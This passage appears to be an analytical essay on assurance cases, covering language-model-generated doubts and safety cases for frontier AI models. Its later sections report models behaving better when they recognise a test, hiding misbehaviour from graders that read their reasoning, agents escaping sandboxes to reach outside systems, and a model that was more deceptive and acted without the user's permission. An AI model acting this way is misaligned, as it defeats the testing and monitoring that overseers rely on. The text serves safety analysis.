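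A fairer test would give several teams with similar experience the same assurance case, with flaws the researchers had planted. Some teams would check a positive argument, some would write an eliminative one, and some would check the positive argument using questions like those QNX asked in 2018. If the last two groups found the same number of flaws in the same time, the benefit would probably come from the questions. The researchers would also need to count false alarms, since a team that doubts everything will find every flaw but waste a lot of time.

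### Doubts suggested by language models

A language model can suggest dozens of doubts in minutes. Viger (2025) argues in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* that this is a relatively safe use of such models because their mistakes create false doubt rather than false confidence. Suppose a model invents an infrared sensor that a car does not have. If an engineer asks whether the car brakes safely at night, the model might wrongly answer yes because of the sensor. If she asks for doubts instead, it might suggest that the sensor could fail, which would only waste her time.

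The argument is sensible, but a long list of doubts from a language model can create false confidence if engineers assume the list is complete. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, worry that automation will tempt people to skip some of the thinking. They add that supervising a model is a different task from writing an argument, and that nobody knows how well people do it.

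Early experiments tested whether models understood the method. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) asked the model 22 questions, such as what types of defeater there are. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. This shows that the model knew the notation, but not that it could find a flaw in a real case. Graydon and Lehman object to such quizzes because the answers are in manuals available online.

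Other researchers compared a model's doubts with a list that people had written. In one study that Graydon and Lehman describe, a model fully matched more than half the doubts on a list for the Large Hadron Collider. Graydon and Lehman point out that published examples may have been in a model's training data, and that most of the examples were small. This kind of score also doesn't count real flaws that the people missed, which are the most useful things a model could find.

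Viger, Murphy and colleagues came closer to a practical test in 2024. They had GPT-4 generate 171 doubts about two industrial cases, one for the collider's protection system and the other for a car's adaptive cruise control. The developers of the cases confirmed 25% of the doubts as reasonable or as pointing to errors in the argument. If each doubt takes ten minutes to review, finding one that the developers confirm takes 40 minutes on average, which seems worthwhile for a critical system.

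Viger also reports a study in which eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases. They added about 32% of the doubts the model generated to their cases. About 30% of the doubts came only from the model and 23% only from the practitioners, which suggests that the two complement each other. But the researchers were evaluating their own tool, and adding a doubt to a case does not show that the doubt revealed a real flaw.

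Even experts may disagree about which doubts are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, re-examined the doubts from the 2024 experiment. Two reviewers had given each doubt a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it explained what was wrong, where the problem lay and why it mattered. For the cruise control case, they agreed on the "why" mark for 42 of 75 doubts, or 56%. Because both reviewers gave the top mark most of the time, they would have agreed on about 57% by chance. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance, was therefore

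(0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02.

The highest value for any of the marks was 0.44. The reviewers thought most of the doubts were well explained, but they often disagreed about which ones were not.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to give the marks, and report that its marks agreed with each reviewer's more than the reviewers' marks agreed with each other. But they tested it on doubts chosen because the reviewers had disagreed about them, so almost any third set of marks would have done well on this measure. In marking what was wrong and why it mattered, the program gave the top mark 169 times out of 184, while the two reviewers gave it 102 and 125 times. A program that gives most doubts the top mark would not help engineers much in deciding which to investigate first.

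These figures may understate what a model can do today, since OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 with much more capable models. A new experiment should judge the doubts by whether they lead engineers to real flaws, not by how well they are written. It should also include engineers who have only a printed checklist of common doubts. Graydon and Lehman suggest this comparison because a checklist might help just as much if a model mostly repeats familiar patterns.

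## What changes when the system is a frontier AI model?

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have begun to prepare safety cases for them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) limits the claim of a safety case to deployment "in a given context". For a train, the context is a railway line with known gradients and weather. A general-purpose model has no such limits, because its users decide what to do with it, and some want to do harm.

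### Failed attempts and closed routes

Much of the evidence about a model is enumerative. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and each task is one instance of the model succeeding or failing. In red-teaming, testers try to get past a model's safeguards or make it do something harmful, and each attempt is also one instance.

Suppose a model tries 300 times to break into a practice computer and fails every time. For the safety argument, a break-in would count as a failure, so the test recorded none. If the attempts are independent, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that the model succeeds on fewer than about 1% of attempts. That may not be reassuring, because an attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting in at least once.

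The argument built on such results is the eliminative part. In an inability argument, developers claim that a model is safe because it could not cause the harm even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for such an argument about cyberattacks, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) later used it as an example. The template's top claim is that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Its two subclaims are that the model would not make conventional attacks more dangerous in any realistic setting and that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

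Developers can list the ways a model might help with conventional attacks and test each one. One of the template's lower claims is that the model scored no higher than an apprentice-level baseline on tasks about software vulnerabilities. A low score rules out that route to harm only if the tasks represent it well and the testers elicited the model's best performance. An attacker with better data or tools might get better results from it. Nobody can write the tasks for novel attacks, so Goemans and colleagues propose watching for such attacks after the model's release.

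An inability argument stops working once the model acquires the ability. Barrett and colleagues expected developers to move on to control arguments (that safeguards would stop a capable model from doing harm) and trustworthiness arguments (that the model would not try). In 2025 they thought an inability argument might still be adequate for current models. By August 2026, OpenAI's models were reaching the company's "critical" level of cyber capability, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). For models like these, developers have to rule out ways the safeguards could fail.

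### When tests stop resembling use

Statistical testing assumes that the tests match real use and that the system stays the same. Both assumptions are harder to defend for a frontier model than for a train.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that can work on one task for a long time. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behaviour.

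Long tasks make this worse because they give a model more opportunities to do something unwanted. If the chance at each step is one in 10,000, something will go wrong in about one in 1,000 runs of a ten-step test, but in 39% of runs of a 5,000-step task. Testers who know the length of real tasks can correct for this difference, but only if the chance per step stays the same throughout the task.

Developers also change their models often, and a new version can be worse. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and would push ahead without asking the user's permission. Good results for the old version would have been weak evidence about the new one. OpenAI's tests found the problem before release,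 which is a reason to repeat the tests for each version.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) anticipated the difficulty in their argument templates for autonomous systems that include machine learning. Developers who use the template for system changes must show that the changes are adequate and correctly implemented. For a frontier model, adequacy is harder to show than correct implementation. A programmer can read a change to ordinary code, but nobody can reliably work out from a model's altered parameters how its behaviour will differ.

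The problem is worst during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The model keeps changing, so no version lasts long enough to build a record. Developers can get some evidence from smaller runs. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. To rely on such evidence, an assessor needs a reason to believe that what holds in the small run will hold in the large one.

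### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a train, a language model can sometimes distinguish a test from real work, perhaps because the task looks artificial, and it may then behave better during the test.

Suppose a model takes a forbidden action on 1% of the tasks it treats as real and 0.1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40% of the tests, the testers will measure a rate of

0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 1% = 0.64%.

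If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the testers will measure a rate of 0.19%, about a fifth of the rate in real use. More tests of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The article gives neither a threshold nor a recognition rate for any current model. Any such rate would depend on the tests and on how the testers detect recognition. Asking a model whether it is in a test may give it the idea, and searching its written reasoning will miss any recognition that it does not write down.

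Training can make the written reasoning less informative. If an automated grader penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out evidence of misbehaviour while still misbehaving. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders not see the reasoning.

Even an accurate recognition rate would not show how far to trust the tests, because a model could recognise every test and still behave the same everywhere. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article on the same guidelines, that OpenAI wants to track whether models also adjust their behaviour. Testers could measure this by giving a model the same tasks with and without the clues that reveal a test. But they can remove only the clues they have noticed, so, as in any eliminative argument, doubt remains about the ones they have missed.

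### Assurance 2.0 applied to a cyber case

Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on part of the cyber template, which they expanded with hypothetical details. Their example claim is that if a new type of attack appears after a model's release, the developer will detect it and take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring must find the attack within one day, staff must revise the safety case within the next five, and the developer must shut the model down within one more. A side-claim is that there will be no delay between these steps.

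For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed that the evidence gave 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in the three steps. Multiplying these gives 43%, and including their figures for four side-claims reduces it to about 20%. In their more cautious calculation, the doubts add up to more than 100%, so they set the confidence to zero.

The inputs are invented, so neither result says anything about a real model. A further calculation does not depend on them. The argument has seven components that must all hold, and to be 95% confident in the whole, an assessor who gives each the same confidence needs

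0.95^(1/7) ≈ 99.3%

in every one. A complete safety case would have many more components. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures, particularly for a prediction that executives will shut down a profitable model when the emergency plan tells them to.

The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic for this example, because time saved on one step can be used for another. If staff revise the safety case in two days instead of five, the developer can take four days to shut the model down and still meet the deadline. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge such dependencies, but neither of their methods can represent them. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, they would use the results mainly to compare arguments or find weak points.

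### Fifty copies of one forecaster

To estimate how likely a doubt is to be justified, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make forecasts, see a summary of each other's answers and revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies went through up to five rounds and stopped early if their answers were close enough.

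Barrett and colleagues first tried this on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. On these questions, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than the site's own forecasts did. The researchers then asked the panel about eight doubts from the cyber template.

| Doubt | Panel's probability that it is justified |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
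| Cyber risks may grow faster than monitoring can keep up | 71% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure may choose biased tasks | 66% |
| Developers have limited visibility of enhancements to the model | 62% |
| Models scheme to get around further training | 19% |

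If these figures were right and the doubts were independent, the chance that all eight were unfounded would be less than one in 3,000. Barrett and colleagues expected developers to deal with most of the doubts before finishing a real case.

When they repeated the whole process ten times, each estimate typically varied by only four to seven percentage points. They count this as an advantage over human experts, who can differ widely. But Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, distinguishes a measure's reliability (its consistency) from its validity (whether it measures the right thing). The repeated runs show reliability. The Metaculus results are some evidence of validity for questions about public events, but nobody knows the right answers for the eight doubts. Fifty copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so their agreement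 is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people who trained separately.

Barrett and colleagues want the estimates to help developers decide which doubts to investigate first. They suggest starting with those most likely to be justified and those that take the least effort to settle. Since seven of the eight estimates are within 11 points of each other, the order would probably depend mostly on effort.

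### Who investigates, and what success is worth

People who build a safety case for their own model have a reason to want the case to succeed. Barrett and colleagues compare them to defence lawyers, whose bias does little harm in court because a prosecutor argues the other side. They propose that the team revise the case after each of three rounds of challenge: by the team itself, by colleagues who did not work on the case, and by outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers. To show what outsiders can find, they cite a review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch.

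In Assurance 2.0, an open doubt removes support from the claim it attacks and from every claim above it. In the example, a reviewer points to evidence that the company would not follow its emergency plan under pressure, so a successful rehearsal of the plan gives little support to the claim about shutting the model down. The developers could respond by letting someone outside the company order the shutdown, which would change the system as well as the argument.

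Barrett and colleagues leave open whether removing a doubt should increase confidence or only restore it to its level before anyone raised the doubt. The train brake example suggests that this depends on whether the assessor had already set aside some probability for unlisted faults. Ben had, so ruling out grit increased his confidence. An assessor who had set nothing aside would have been too confident at the start. She would lose confidence when a reviewer mentioned grit and at best recover it after the test.

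### Doubt about the world outside the model

Barrett and colleagues suggest adding contextual doubt to the three kinds of residual doubt in Assurance 2.0. Contextual doubt comes from conditions outside the developer's control. For example, attackers may acquire new tools, or another company may connect the model to equipment its developers never considered. A safety case can then fail even though the model and the original evidence haven't changed.

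The existing method already covers such doubts under Rushby's second claim, that the assumptions describe the world correctly, and a developer could write the relevant conditions as side-claims. A separate category is still useful because testing the model cannot settle these doubts, and someone has to monitor the world instead.

That leads to a difficulty that Barrett and colleagues describe but do not solve. Developers cannot test for novel attacks, so they rely on monitoring, which may miss an attack because it is novel. Assurance 2.0 requires developers to assess the risk of this residual doubt, but they cannot estimate the harm from an attack that nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more effort into resilience, so that an argument can rest on society's ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of attack.

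### Tests that were not isolated

In July 2026, during a cyber test, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) reached the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The testers had wrongly assumed that a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, isolated the test from the outside world.

A false assumption of this kind defeats the argument that the test was safe to run. It also casts doubt on what the test measured, because a model that can reach outside help may get a result it could not have reached alone. If several tests shared the same sandbox, the doubt spreads to all of them, as it did when Hobbs and his colleagues learned that one instrument had been out of calibration.

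The general doubt, that a model might get out of its sandbox, was already familiar, since sandboxes exist to prevent this. It is less clear whether anyone had written down the particular weakness before July. The long-running model's failures were different. OpenAI says its evaluations had not captured them, so they were unlisted, at least in the tests.

By September, OpenAI's engineers clearly knew that an agent might escape. The company had paused some training for two weeks in the summer to harden and red-team its research environments. Even so, an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to the report that thezvi quotes. The work had not removed the doubt, because the engineers could not infer from closing the gaps red-teaming had revealed that no others remained.

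OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI no longer relies on sandboxing alone. It trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors all internal deployments in which a model uses tools, and has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out. This change is sensible because monitoring is still useful if the claim about isolation turns out to be false again.

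### What developers now require

In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability. That complexity also weakens the inference from small training runs to large ones.

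The documentation must cover three kinds of safeguard. Alignment training should make the model less inclined to misbehave, for example by removing flawed tasks that reward cheating. Containment should keep it in its sandbox, and monitoring should catch what gets past the other two. 卜 reports several further requirements:

- Somebody other than the authors must write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must answer it.
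- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, must review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.
- Training must pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- The developer must have a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem could invalidate the case.
- Auditors must have enough access to check that the case is valid.

The dissenting report brings eliminative argument into the approval process, and the plan for pausing treats a new doubt much as Assurance 2.0 does. Because vetoes are individual, a single reviewer who finds a doubt convincing can block approval. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to train the model. Barrett and colleagues recommend that some of the people looking for flaws come from outside. Giving auditors access would help only if someone acts on what they find.

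The Indian Express notes that the September guidelines cover training by reinforcement learning but not deployment. In November, OpenAI described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before wider release. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how the model will behave, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains access to the world.

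OpenAI went further in a proposal for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026), it wants companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. For the first limit, companies would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist admits that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures.

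The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in a frontier safety case. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. It could supply such guidelines, but it would be a body set up by the developers.

### Is elimination premature?

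Engineers can use the laws of motion to list every way a train could pass a signal, but there is no comparable theory of how a frontier model can fail. A critic can therefore argue that developers are ruling out only the failures they happen to have seen, and that the catch-all for unlisted failures may hold most of the risk. The unexpected failures of the long-running model support this view. So does Kasirzadeh's list of neglected problems, which includes harm from several models acting together or through long chains of indirect causes, and basic limits on what red-teaming can find.

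Defenders of current practice can reply that developers can support a limited claim without a complete theory. OpenAI describes its approach as defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection to reduce dependence on any one. If three safeguards each independently miss one dangerous action in ten, only one in 1,000 gets past all three, whatever made the model attempt it.

The weak point is the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose that in 2% of cases the model recognises the safeguards and avoids all of them. Then about 2.1% of dangerous actions get through, 21 times as many as if the failures were independent, and a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly change the figure. Developers can't know whether their safeguards fail together without some understanding of how models fail.

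The reply is stronger for the claim "No agent in this training run can reach the live internet" than for the claim "This model would not misuse an internet connection." The first is mainly about networks and permissions, which engineers understand fairly well. They can list the connections, cut them and watch for traffic that should not exist. They can still get this wrong, as the events of July and September show, but a network alarm can reveal the mistake, and someone can stop the run. The second claim is about what the model would do in situations nobody has tried, including those in which it believes no one is watching. Layers of monitoring can limit the damage if that claim is false, but a clean record under monitoring is weak evidence that it is true.

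thezvi's verdict on the September guidelines is that they might not be enough but would be a great advance if OpenAI carried them out in full. That seems fair for training runs that developers can contain, observe and stop. It is harder to accept for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because a developer who later discovers a new doubt cannot call the copies back.
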